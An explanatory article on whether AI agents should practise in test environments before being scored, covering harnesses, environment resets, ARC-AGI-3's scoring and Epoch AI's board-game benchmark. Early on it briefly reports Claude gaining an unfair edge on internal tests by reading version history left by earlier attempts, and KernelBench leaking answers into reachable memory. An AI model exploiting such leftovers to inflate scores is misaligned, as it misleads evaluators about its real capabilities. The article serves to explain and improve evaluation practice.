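# Letting AI agents practise in the test environment before they are scored

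## What practice before a scored test means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act. The model itself only takes in and produces text. A program passes its output to the tools, feeds back the results, and repeats this until the job ends or time runs out. Companies, researchers and governments test what agents can do by setting them tasks in a working environment, such as a copy of an office's files and software, and scoring the outcome. Some tests let the agent explore or practise in the environment before scoring begins, while others score it the first time it acts there. Evaluators disagree about which is better, largely because practice changes what a score measures as well as how high it is.

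### Agents, environments and benchmarks

People in the field use the word "agent" loosely. A common definition, which appears in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), is a model plus a *harness* (sometimes called a scaffold), the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The harness can have a large effect on scores. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on 174 tasks in a simulated software firm. The model scored 44.9% with a catalogue of 60 purpose-built tools and 67.2% when a command line was added. A score therefore reflects the model and harness together, and improving the harness between two tests can raise the score without any change to the model.

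The *environment* is whatever the agent acts in during a test, such as software, files, tools, a simulated world or sometimes a physical place. It has a state, meaning that actions leave effects. If the agent creates a file, the file is still there at the next step. *Evaluation*, a guide from the chip maker NVIDIA, defines a *benchmark* as a repeatable, versioned evaluation on top of an environment, with a fixed selection of tasks and fixed rules for comparing contestants. Developers can also use an environment purely for training, without a benchmark, so an agent can spend time in an environment without working on a benchmark's tasks.

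Older benchmarks mostly marked answers to questions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an *agentic benchmark* as one that sets a task for the agent to complete from end to end and judges the result. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent may report that it has booked a flight, but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

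### One test run, from start to score

For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) built 33 simulated projects of the kind that bankers, consultants and lawyers work on. A project has 166 files on average and at least nine office applications. One task asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, and the agent must find the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in the annual accounts. The agent receives the request once, then opens files, does the calculation and replies. It fails if it takes more than 250 steps. A second AI model checks the reply against a list of criteria, and the agent passes only if the reply meets all of them. Each agent attempts each task eight times because agents behave differently from one run to the next.

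Repeated attempts are separate measurements only if none of them helps the next. Evaluators therefore *reset* the environment, returning it to its starting condition before each attempt. This is easy to get wrong. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left behind by earlier attempts. Zhu and colleagues found that KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's code could reach them. Their checklist for benchmark builders includes clearing all old data before a new task and keeping the answers where the agent cannot get at them.

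If the test environment is not fully reset before scoring, anything left from earlier runs can help the agent, which amounts to practice that nobody authorized. After a full reset, practice can help only through what the agent or its developers saved outside the environment, or what the evaluator deliberately restores.

### Four levels of practice access

*Practice access* is permission to explore or act in the test environment before the scored attempt. The degree of access can vary, as it can for someone starting a new job.

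Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, contrast a job candidate, who solves a case from a prepared packet, with an employee, who works inside a company that existed long before the task did. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from donated records. In some of its jobs an employee can see 775 files, while experts who picked out the materials for a single task typically chose nine. Three agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when they had the experts' packets and 68.0% when they had everything the employee could see. Yet when they found the evidence they needed, they passed about equally often in both settings (82.7% and 84.2%). With only eight tasks these figures are rough, but most of the extra difficulty seems to have come from finding the evidence, which tends to get easier after a few weeks in a job.

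Hua and Lian did not let their agents practise in the test environment before the scored task. In a test that did allow practice, the scored task might be to audit a change of supplier.

At the lowest level, *documents only*, the agent may read the staff handbook, the manuals for the record system and the policy on naming folders, but it cannot open the shared drive until the audit begins. This barely counts as practice, because the audit is still a *first encounter*, a scored attempt in an environment the agent has never acted in. A pass shows that the agent can work in an unfamiliar environment from a description of it. If the handbook is out of date, the score also depends on how soon the agent notices.

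The next arrangement is *the environment without tasks*. The agent can explore the drive and try the tools, but it doesn't know what it will be asked to do. *Studying Without a Syllabus* (Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on six benchmarks. A system explored each environment within a spending limit and left files for the agent that would take the test. It saw no sample tasks, answers or feedback from the real test. In the pharmaceutical company, such a system might index all 775 files and note that supplier approvals are in a folder where a newcomer wouldn't look. The audit score would then reflect both the agent's familiarity with the files and the system's guess about what would be useful to know. Such guesses can be wrong. One method in the study, which sorts documents into a browsable hierarchy, raised the average score from 0.197 to 0.471 on a collection of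 about 100,000 documents but lowered it from 0.260 to 0.227 on the files of a fictional law firm.

An agent given *practice tasks* might work through last year's audits, receive marks on them, and then face new ones. The new audits are *held-out tasks*, which neither the agent nor its developers have seen. *AutoOnboarder* (Arora and Liu, 2026) used this method with insurance forms for genetic sequencing, where the agent must either complete the form or stop and report what is wrong with the patient's record. The agent was allowed 20 practice cases and scored on 180 others. The records could contain 23 types of error, more than the number of practice cases, so memorising those cases could not cover the test. A score after such practice measures trained competence at a particular job. How far that competence carries over to other jobs depends on how much the scored tasks resemble the practised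 ones. If the new audits were last year's with only the names changed, the score would measure very little beyond the practice itself.

Finally, the agent may have had access to *the scored tasks themselves*. It has already done this same audit, perhaps several times. Whether its score then means anything depends on what it saw, because an agent that has read the finished audit can reproduce it. Vidgen and colleagues published all 480 of their tasks with the grading criteria and model answers, so any developer can practise on the scored tasks. The answers can also end up in a model's training data by accident, a problem known as *contamination*.

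But some evaluators deliberately have an agent repeat the same task. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an agent plays the opening segment of an obscure board game ten times, and only the last two playthroughs count. The agent has the rulebook but must discover through play which 21 objectives earn points. By the first scored playthrough, it has played the same segment eight times without seeing an answer sheet, so a high final score can reflect real improvement.

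### Where practice is stored

Practice helps later only if it produces a *study artifact*, such as a page of notes or a map, or changes the model itself. In the board game, the artifact is the agent's notes. The record of play grows too long for the model to hold, so the harness condenses it from time to time, and the agent can keep specific facts only by writing them in its notes. Notes vary in quality and become outdated. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) placed agents in 18 unfamiliar environments that changed without announcement, and compared their scores with and without their saved experience. The agents generally recorded the structure of an environment more completely than the rules for making decisions in it. An evaluator can also provide earlier experience directly. The test procedure in *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for testing agents' memory, loads earlier conversations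 into the memory system before the first question.

Practice can also produce code. The exploring system of Samuel and colleagues could leave behind scripts, search indexes and new tools as well as written guidance. Arora and Liu went further and allowed changes to the harness's source code, the standing instructions and the choice of model.

Practice can also change the model's *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. Arora and Liu note that this usually takes thousands of examples or a lot of expensive trial and error. It is also the hardest form of practice to undo. An evaluator can find out how much a notes file contributed by deleting it and rerunning the test, but undoing a change to the weights requires an earlier copy of the model, which outsiders may not have.

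That leaves the state of the environment itself, such as the version history that Claude read. A finished audit left in a colleague's folder would do the same for the agent in the pharmaceutical company.

### Who does the practising

The agent that takes the test may not be the one that practised. The same agent did both in the board game, but in the experiments of Samuel and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 did the open-ended exploring and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, took the test with its weights and harness unchanged. Any gain in Haiku's score is therefore partly due to Opus. Arora and Liu also had one agent prepare another, and they repeated the whole preparation three times with the same 20 cases. The three resulting agents scored 0.323, 0.501 and 0.199 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they tested the first of these agents three times, its score varied by less than 0.02. Three repetitions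 are few, but the spread is wide enough that a single score after preparation by another agent may depend more on how the preparation went than on the agent under test.

People also practise on an agent's behalf. Evaluators and developers try different instructions, tools and settings to get the best performance they can from a model, which is known as *capability elicitation*. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, treats this as a normal part of testing, provided that evaluators tune on different items from the ones they report. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the reported items one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.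 In the terms used above, elicitation is access to practice tasks, with humans doing the practising. A rule that forbids the agent to enter the environment before the test doesn't prevent this, so an agent can enter for the first time with a harness that its developers have spent a long time fitting to that environment.

### Three readings of one score

Suppose an agent passes 70% of the company's audits. If it first opened the shared drive that morning and worked out how things were arranged as it went, the score is evidence that it can learn. If it had spent a month on last year's audits, the score is evidence of trained competence, and if its training data included the finished reports, the score is evidence of recall. Real scores usually reflect a mixture of these. Practice can produce useful *familiarization*, which is learning how an environment works in a way that helps with new tasks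 in it, but it can also spoil a score through *memorization*, which is storing answers or action sequences that help only with tasks or layouts already seen. A single score does not separate the two. A high score after practice also doesn't show that the agent learned anything, since it might have done as well on arrival. Epoch AI therefore also runs its game with just two playthroughs, both scored, and subtracts that result from the score after practice.

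Evaluators want test scores to measure different things. Doubao's *EdgeBench* (2026), whose tasks each run for at least twelve hours, argues that most benchmarks measure what a model already knows but not how it learns from an environment.

A practice period is an unscored stretch of time or number of attempts before scoring begins. Some people think only the first encounter should count, because an agent's performance in an environment where it could not have rehearsed is the best evidence of general ability. Supporters of practice periods answer that people learn most jobs by doing them, and that a test without practice does not measure the ability to improve. Others, who test for dangerous capabilities and worry about scores that are too low, would give the agent all the preparation an attacker could obtain.

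## The case for scoring the first encounter

The argument for scoring only the first encounter rests on the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He proposed it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), when AI developers mostly compared their systems with people by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games. Chollet objected that skill depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice. With unlimited training data, developers can make a system as skilled at one task as they like, but they learn little about how it would handle a task that nobody prepared it for.

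The definition has four ingredients. *Scope* is the range of tasks under consideration. *Priors* are what the system knows before it starts on a task, and *experience* is what it takes in while learning the task. *Generalization difficulty* is how far the situations it must handle differ from those it has already met. Chollet's full formula is elaborate, but for a single task its core is a ratio:

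generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two agents with the same starting knowledge both pass 90% of the pharmaceutical company's audits, one after two practice audits and the other after two hundred. A test that scores only the final audits gives them the same mark. By Chollet's definition the first agent is far more intelligent, but an evaluator who doesn't count the practice audits can't tell.

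Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. The case for scoring the first encounter can rest on that weaker claim, since an evaluator may want to measure learning whatever it is called. The definition only requires evaluators to count practice, not to forbid it. Scoring the first encounter is the simplest way to count it, because counting starts at the agent's first action.

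### A game without instructions

Chollet later co-founded the ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) Prize Foundation, which builds tests around this definition. Its first two benchmarks consisted of static puzzles. The third, released in March 2026 and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a set of 135 small video games. The foundation defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

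The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The instructions tell the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to format its reply, but not what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes an early game in which the player has to move around a map, apply several transformations to a symbol and bring it to a matching object. A newcomer has to work all of this out by trying things and watching what changes.

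The designers tried to ensure that every player is a newcomer. They left out numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only basic knowledge, for instance that objects persist and can collide. They also checked that the games differ from one another. If a single program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, which limits how much anyone can gain by preparing on the public set.

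Each game in ARC-AGI-3 has at least six levels, and the first serves as a tutorial. It is easy enough that an agent pressing keys at random will occasionally finish it, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The first level is the closest thing to a practice period, but an agent's actions there still count towards the score.

ARC Prize distinguishes *exploration*, actions that probe how the game works, from *execution*, actions that carry out a plan, and its score counts both. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a reset also counts as an action and returns the agent only to the start of the current level, so the agent can't replay earlier levels for practice. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, and neither does tool use that leaves the game unchanged, so an agent can save actions by reasoning for longer before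 each move.

When the first encounter is scored, an agent has to do all its learning during that attempt. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns this way by keeping written records. Each agent tests a guess about the rules with a short batch of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in its own files. Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games. The best version scored 75.56 out of 100 on a public competition leaderboard.

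### How the score works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each level that the agent completes:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human figure comes from people playing the game for the first time. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An agent that beats the baseline can earn at most 115%, which stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The formula printed in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text also gives 115% as the maximum.)

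The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. The final score is the average over all games.

Here is an invented game with six levels, in which the agent explores a good deal on level 1 and never finishes level 6.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
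|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 1.15 (2.25 before the cap) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 25 | 50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 3.20 |
| 6 | 50 | unfinished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 9.71 and the weights add up to 21, so the game score is 9.71 ÷ 21, or about 46%. The agent completed levels with a combined weight of 15, so it could not have scored more than 15 ÷ 21, or about 71%, however well it played them.

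The weights make the penalty for exploration smaller on early levels. The agent used 30 more actions than the baseline on level 1, which lowered its score by only 4.5 percentage points. The same excess on level 5 would have lowered it by 16 points. An agent scores best by learning as much as possible in the tutorial, although nobody tells the models how the scoring works.

### Why only a person's first run counts

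The human baseline also has to come from newcomers. In the 2025 preview, ARC Prize found that players who kept repeating a game eventually finished it in the fewest possible actions. By then they had nothing left to explore. Suppose a person needs 30 actions to finish a level for the first time and 10 once they know the way. An agent that finishes in 30 on its first attempt has learned as efficiently as the person did, but with a baseline of 10 it would score 11%.

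For the full benchmark, ARC Prize brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 participants, who received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and the same information as the models. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people solved it independently.

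The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the baseline for each level at launch was the second-best of about ten first-time players. The foundation soon found that in at least one level, an early choice that the player had no way of judging could rule out the shortest route, so a very low baseline partly reflected luck. It moved the baseline to the median player among those who completed the level, which means the third-best if four people completed it. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, because under the old cap a player could beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still end up below 100%. Together the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

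### From under 1% to 99.9%

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The best result in the technical report is 0.5%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the next models of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%.

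OpenAI thought the harness was partly to blame. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarized the older history. With this version, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

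In September the foundation tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The adapter run cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for the standard run. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, only the 62.7% is comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because both came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score still rose eightfold between two successive models.

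Astra also needed less exploration than people to learn the games. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could solve the games, but it found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation called the result a milestone but declined to call the model AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

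Neither harness let Astra practise, so both scores come from first encounters. The 37-point gap between them depends on how much of the model's reasoning from one move was still available on the next. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness. An evaluator who forbids practice therefore still has to decide how much the agent may remember during the attempt, because that affects what the score measures. The standard harness tests whether a model can choose for itself what to write down, while the adapter is closer to how OpenAI's customers use the model.

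The gap persists in later models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes results from December 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard harness, at 81.2%.

### Cumulative and simple regret

The choice between scoring the first encounter and scoring after practice closely parallels the choice between two measures of regret in the mathematics of trial and error. *Regret* is how much worse a learner did than it could have done by making the best choice from the start. *Cumulative regret* adds up this shortfall over every attempt, including each exploratory mistake. *Simple regret* measures only the shortfall of the learner's final choice, so earlier mistakes don't count.

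An agent in the pharmaceutical company might have ten supplier forms to file. It can file a form in three ways, which take 10, 12 and 40 actions, and it can find out how long each takes only by trying it. One agent tries the 12-action way, then the 40-action way, then the 10-action way, which it uses for the remaining forms. A more cautious agent also starts with the 12-action way, finds it acceptable and uses it for all ten.

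| | Total actions | Cumulative regret | Simple regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best way from the start | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent that tries all three | 132 | 32 | 0 |
| Agent that keeps the first | 120 | 20 | 2 |

An evaluator who scores all ten forms will prefer the cautious agent, which has lower cumulative regret, but one who allows nine forms for practice and scores the tenth will prefer the explorer, which has lower simple regret.

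ARC-AGI-3 is close to a test of cumulative regret, although its score isn't a plain sum because the level scores are squared and weighted. The board game that Epoch AI uses counts only the last two of ten playthroughs, so it is closer to a test of simple regret.

Which measure is better depends on how much harm exploration does in real use. If completing the task in 40 actions means sending a supplier thirty pointless emails, the company bears the consequences and the score should include them. If the agent can experiment on a copy of the filing system, its mistakes waste little more than computing time, so the score should measure the final choice.

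The length of the job matters too. The explorer's cumulative regret stays at 32 however many forms it files, while the cautious agent's grows by 2 with each form. Their regret is equal after 16 forms, and after 100 the cautious agent has wasted 200 actions. Counting every mistake therefore favours caution only in a short test, where the explorer has little time to benefit from what it learned.

### Objections to ARC-AGI-3 and to first encounters

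Some of the criticism concerns the scoring rule. The score combines completion with the square of efficiency, so very different performances can get similar scores. An agent that finishes all six levels of a game with twice the human number of actions scores 25%. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6 ÷ 21, or 29%. Many people would say the first agent understood the game better.

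The foundation squares the ratio to penalize blind search. The winner of its 2025 preview competition completed 18 levels but took 255,964 actions. In one game it made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect before it learned which parts of the screen responded. A score based only on completion would treat this kind of search as equal to understanding. The technical report argues that an unsquared ratio would still be too generous, because it gives half marks for taking twice as many actions as a person. This is a reasonable defence of penalizing extra actions, but it doesn't explain why completion and efficiency should be combined in one number. Publishing the number of levels completed beside the score would remove most of the ambiguity.

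A related rule may be harsher than the foundation acknowledges. To save money, the foundation stops an agent that uses five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect negligible, since finishing a level that slowly would earn only 4%. But the levels come in a fixed order, so an agent stopped on level 2 cannot play levels 3 to 6, which account for most of the score. An agent that starts slowly therefore gets almost nothing, even if it would have played the later levels well.

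The human baseline has also drawn criticism. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people solved each one. But in its table of 342 attempts at the public games, people finished the whole game only 145 times (42%), and only 2 of 14 players finished the hardest one. Since the baseline for a level includes only people who completed it, the typical participant scores well below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

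The median successful player is still a sensible baseline for efficiency, because someone who gave up on a level has no action count to compare. But a score of 100% means matching or beating a successful player's pace across every game, which readers can easily mistake for average human performance. In March, this baseline made the models look somewhat further behind ordinary people than they were, though a score below 1% was far behind by any measure. It also means Astra's later results beat a standard well above the average participant's performance.

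A low score may also have causes other than slow learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text, so that a model no longer had to interpret a large coloured grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the private games at launch, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer finished in fewer steps. The text versions were only approximate, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, and the public games are easier than the private ones, but the result still suggests that some of the early failures came from trouble reading the screen. The foundation replies that models can handle the format, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness built by people who had studied similar games. But that harness may have helped the model read the grid.

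A deeper difficulty is that Chollet's own definition divides by priors as well as experience, while ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions an agent takes inside a game. A model may have trained on thousands of similar games beforehand, and the action count excludes that training. People also bring years of experience, often including video games. Keeping the test games private and unusual reduces the problem, but the score still measures how quickly an agent learns a new game given everything it already knows.

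The most practical objection to scoring the first encounter is that deployed agents are rarely new to their work for long. A company that uses an agent for supplier audits will have it do hundreds, and may not mind if the first few are slow. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use the settings that best match real use. That advice was about memory within an attempt, but the same reasoning would support letting an agent become familiar with its workplace before anyone scores it.

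According to The Decoder, Chollet argues that general intelligence means being able to solve any new task independently. Ordinary people can do this in the games without instructions or tools, so a truly general system shouldn't need special preparation either. A score earned after a month in one company's files is also hard to apply to another company, because every customer's files are new to the agent on its first day. The agent faces an unfamiliar environment again whenever someone replaces the software or reorganizes the folders. If one early mistake could delete records or send money to the wrong account, the company needs to know how the agent behaves before it has learned the environment.

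These replies justify measuring first encounters, but they don't show that a first-encounter score predicts how good an agent will become. Two agents might pass the same share of audits on their first day, and a month later one might have built a useful index of the files while the other still searches from scratch. ARC-AGI-3 measures learning, but in games that people typically play for seven or eight minutes. To find out what an agent can learn over days or weeks, an evaluator has to give it that much time.

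## The case for a practice period before scoring

Supporters of practice periods want evaluators to let agents learn the environment before scoring them, as employers usually do with new staff. A new auditor, for example, spends some weeks learning where the files are and which approvals matter before a manager assesses the work. Supporters argue that a worker's performance after training matters more to a company because that period lasts much longer.

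The comparison with employees is strongest for work that no developer could have prepared the agent for. ByteDance Seed, the AI research team that built EdgeBench, points out that private records and internal tools never appear in training data, and that existing data usually leaves out the trial and error by which experts reached their results. An agent can learn these things only on the job. A test that scores the agent on its first encounter with the environment measures it before it has gained knowledge that any real user would let it acquire.

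Learning on the job is also worth measuring for its own sake. According to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), a system that could learn unfamiliar work would be far more capable than its first attempts suggest, and it might gain dangerous abilities after release that earlier tests had missed.

The argument assumes that a deployed agent stays in one environment, which is only partly true. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tested agents while they were given more and more tools, written skills and specialist helper agents. Some agents began to fail tasks they had previously solved, although nobody had changed the model. In the worst case, the benchmark's measure of performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7%. The result shows that an upgrade can worsen the performance of an agent that was doing well, though not that practice goes out of date, since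 these agents carried no experience forward. A score earned after practice is most informative when the agent's workplace changes slowly.

### Eight games to learn, two to score

Epoch AI's board game benchmark, EBR-bench, tests the case for practice. It uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a game in which a player crosses a wilderness and pursues missions while creatures and obstacles get in the way. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it, and because it consists almost entirely of cards, so weak vision can't explain a poor result. The benchmark covers only the first five in-game days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. Those five days take an experienced person two to four hours to play, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

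The agent is told that the first eight of its ten playthroughs are for learning and that its score is the better of the last two. The 21 objectives are missions, rewards and notable events. The agent can read the rulebook, look up cards and view the map. Epoch repeats the whole run five times for each model.

The agent's memory is the weak point. The harness condenses the record of play whenever it reaches 250,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which happens several times in a single playthrough. By the ninth game, the agent has little record of the first beyond its own notes. To improve, it has to notice why a game went badly, write down something useful, and later find the note and act on it. It is impossible to tell from the score alone which of these steps failed.

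The point at which the harness summarizes also affects scores. In August 2026 Epoch compared the 250,000-token limit with a much higher one. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better with the lower limit, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse. Out of 21 objectives, these differences are about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, as much as most models have gained from practice. Epoch now uses the lower limit for every model except the Claude Fable series.

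### Separating learning from a good start

Epoch's *learning score* is the model's result with practice minus its result in a control run. In the control run, the model starts afresh, has only two playthroughs, and is told to score as high as possible immediately.

Suppose an agent reaches 9 and 11 objectives in the two scored playthroughs after practice, and 8 and 6 in the control run. Its learning score is 11 − 8 = 3 objectives. Using the better of two playthroughs on both sides keeps the comparison fair. If Epoch had compared the best of ten playthroughs with the best of two, the longer run would usually have scored higher through luck alone. The agent can also learn during the control run, since notes from its first playthrough can help in the second. The learning score therefore measures the gain from eight more playthroughs, which may be less than everything the agent learned.

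Epoch also recruited 15 people in July and August 2026 from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and two dropped out. Participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a 25% bonus if they reached 10 objectives and another 25% if they reached 15. They used a text interface built on the same game engine as the agents' version and had almost the same information. Because ten playthroughs can take a working week or more, Epoch let them stop early, but they had to declare in advance that their next two playthroughs would be scored, so that they couldn't pick out two good games afterwards.

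People can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch had to calculate their learning scores differently. It subtracted the better of a person's first two playthroughs from the better of the last two. This may exaggerate human learning, because participants knew that the early games didn't count and could have treated them as throwaways. Epoch read the game records and found that participants had made an earnest effort from the start, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The group was also small, and its members had varying experience with games in general and with this one. The average human score is a rough reference point and a poor guide to how a typical newcomer would do.

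### Flat results in July, gains by October

In Epoch's first results, published on July 1, 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played the segment 30 times, with the first 24 playthroughs for learning, and showed no improvement. Their scores stayed far below the 20 objectives that one experienced human player had reached. Newer models outscored those of a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher level.

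Much of the trouble came from a rule about fatigue. Each point of fatigue takes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The deck is thus the player's health, remaining time and supply of useful cards all at once. Epoch AI compared the models with an expert and with random play:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |
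| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |

The expert dealt with threats with little loss before going after objectives. The models often rushed towards the objectives and took avoidable damage, and they repeated this mistake in game after game.

The models also made little use of their chances to experiment, so permission to practise did little for them. Players choose from four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which gives 32 basic types of deck, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Yet each model used one type in at least half of its learning playthroughs, and one model never tried another. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the scored ones. The standard run also limits experimentation, since even a perfectly systematic player could try only 8 of the 32 types in eight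 learning games.

Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The models reached between 2 and 3.5 more objectives with it, and a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. So part of the difficulty was working out what to write down. But the models still did much worse than the expert when they had the first guide, which suggests that they also had trouble following good advice.

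In July, learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero, but they had risen by October. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and that other leading models gained between two and three. Epoch attributes the improvement to better note-taking.

The gain of five is the best result from several models and settings, each with only a handful of runs, so it is probably partly due to luck. The gains of two to three are harder to attribute to luck because more than one model achieved them. Epoch also tried runs of 18 playthroughs, but the extra games made little difference, so it dropped them to save money.

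### One overpowered card

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, improved in a way Epoch had not planned for. It scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called this a creative way to break the benchmark. The card lets a player bypass much of the game, including managing fatigue and planning efficient routes. Earlier models had also used the card, but none had worked out how much it could do.

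On September 22 Epoch banned the card and deleted it from the agents' reference material. It acknowledged that the strategy was legitimate and that the best player in its human study had also used it, but said the benchmark should measure how well a model learns the whole game rather than whether it finds "one weird trick". Epoch also tested several other leading models with and without the card and found no significant difference in their scores, so it considers the older results still comparable.

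A good argument against the ban is that a practice period exists so that an agent can discover things a newcomer would miss, and Astra had found the most valuable thing in the game. A company would be delighted if its auditor found a legitimate way to finish a month's work in an afternoon. Changing the rules after one contestant has won also makes a benchmark harder to trust.

Epoch's decision is still defensible. When a model scores 21 out of 21 by one route, the test can't show whether it learned anything else or measure further improvement. A trick that becomes well known may also end up in the training data of later models, which would then need no practice to find it. A perfect score also doesn't show that Astra learned the trick by playing. It might have seen the card's potential as soon as it read the text, and only a comparison with the two-playthrough control would settle that.

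As a side experiment, Epoch plans to keep testing new models with the card allowed, which preserves some of what the ban removes. The human reference lines are still a problem because the study ended before the ban. A model must now match the top human's score without the card that person used.

### What the auditors criticized

Epoch had already paid an outside organization, Generality Labs, to audit the benchmark in July. The auditors thought highly of the game, apart from a bug that Epoch later fixed, but were less convinced that it measured learning well. They thought it "may measure continual learning" (learning that accumulates over time) but g
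ives the models too little help to show what they can do.

They observed that an agent could carry lessons forward only through its notes and the automatic summaries, and they suggested switching each off to see how much it contributed. Epoch AI replied that an agent whose record overflows several times per game could hardly play without them, and offered the two-playthrough control as an approximation. That control can show whether playing more games helps, but not whether the improvement comes from the notes or the summaries.

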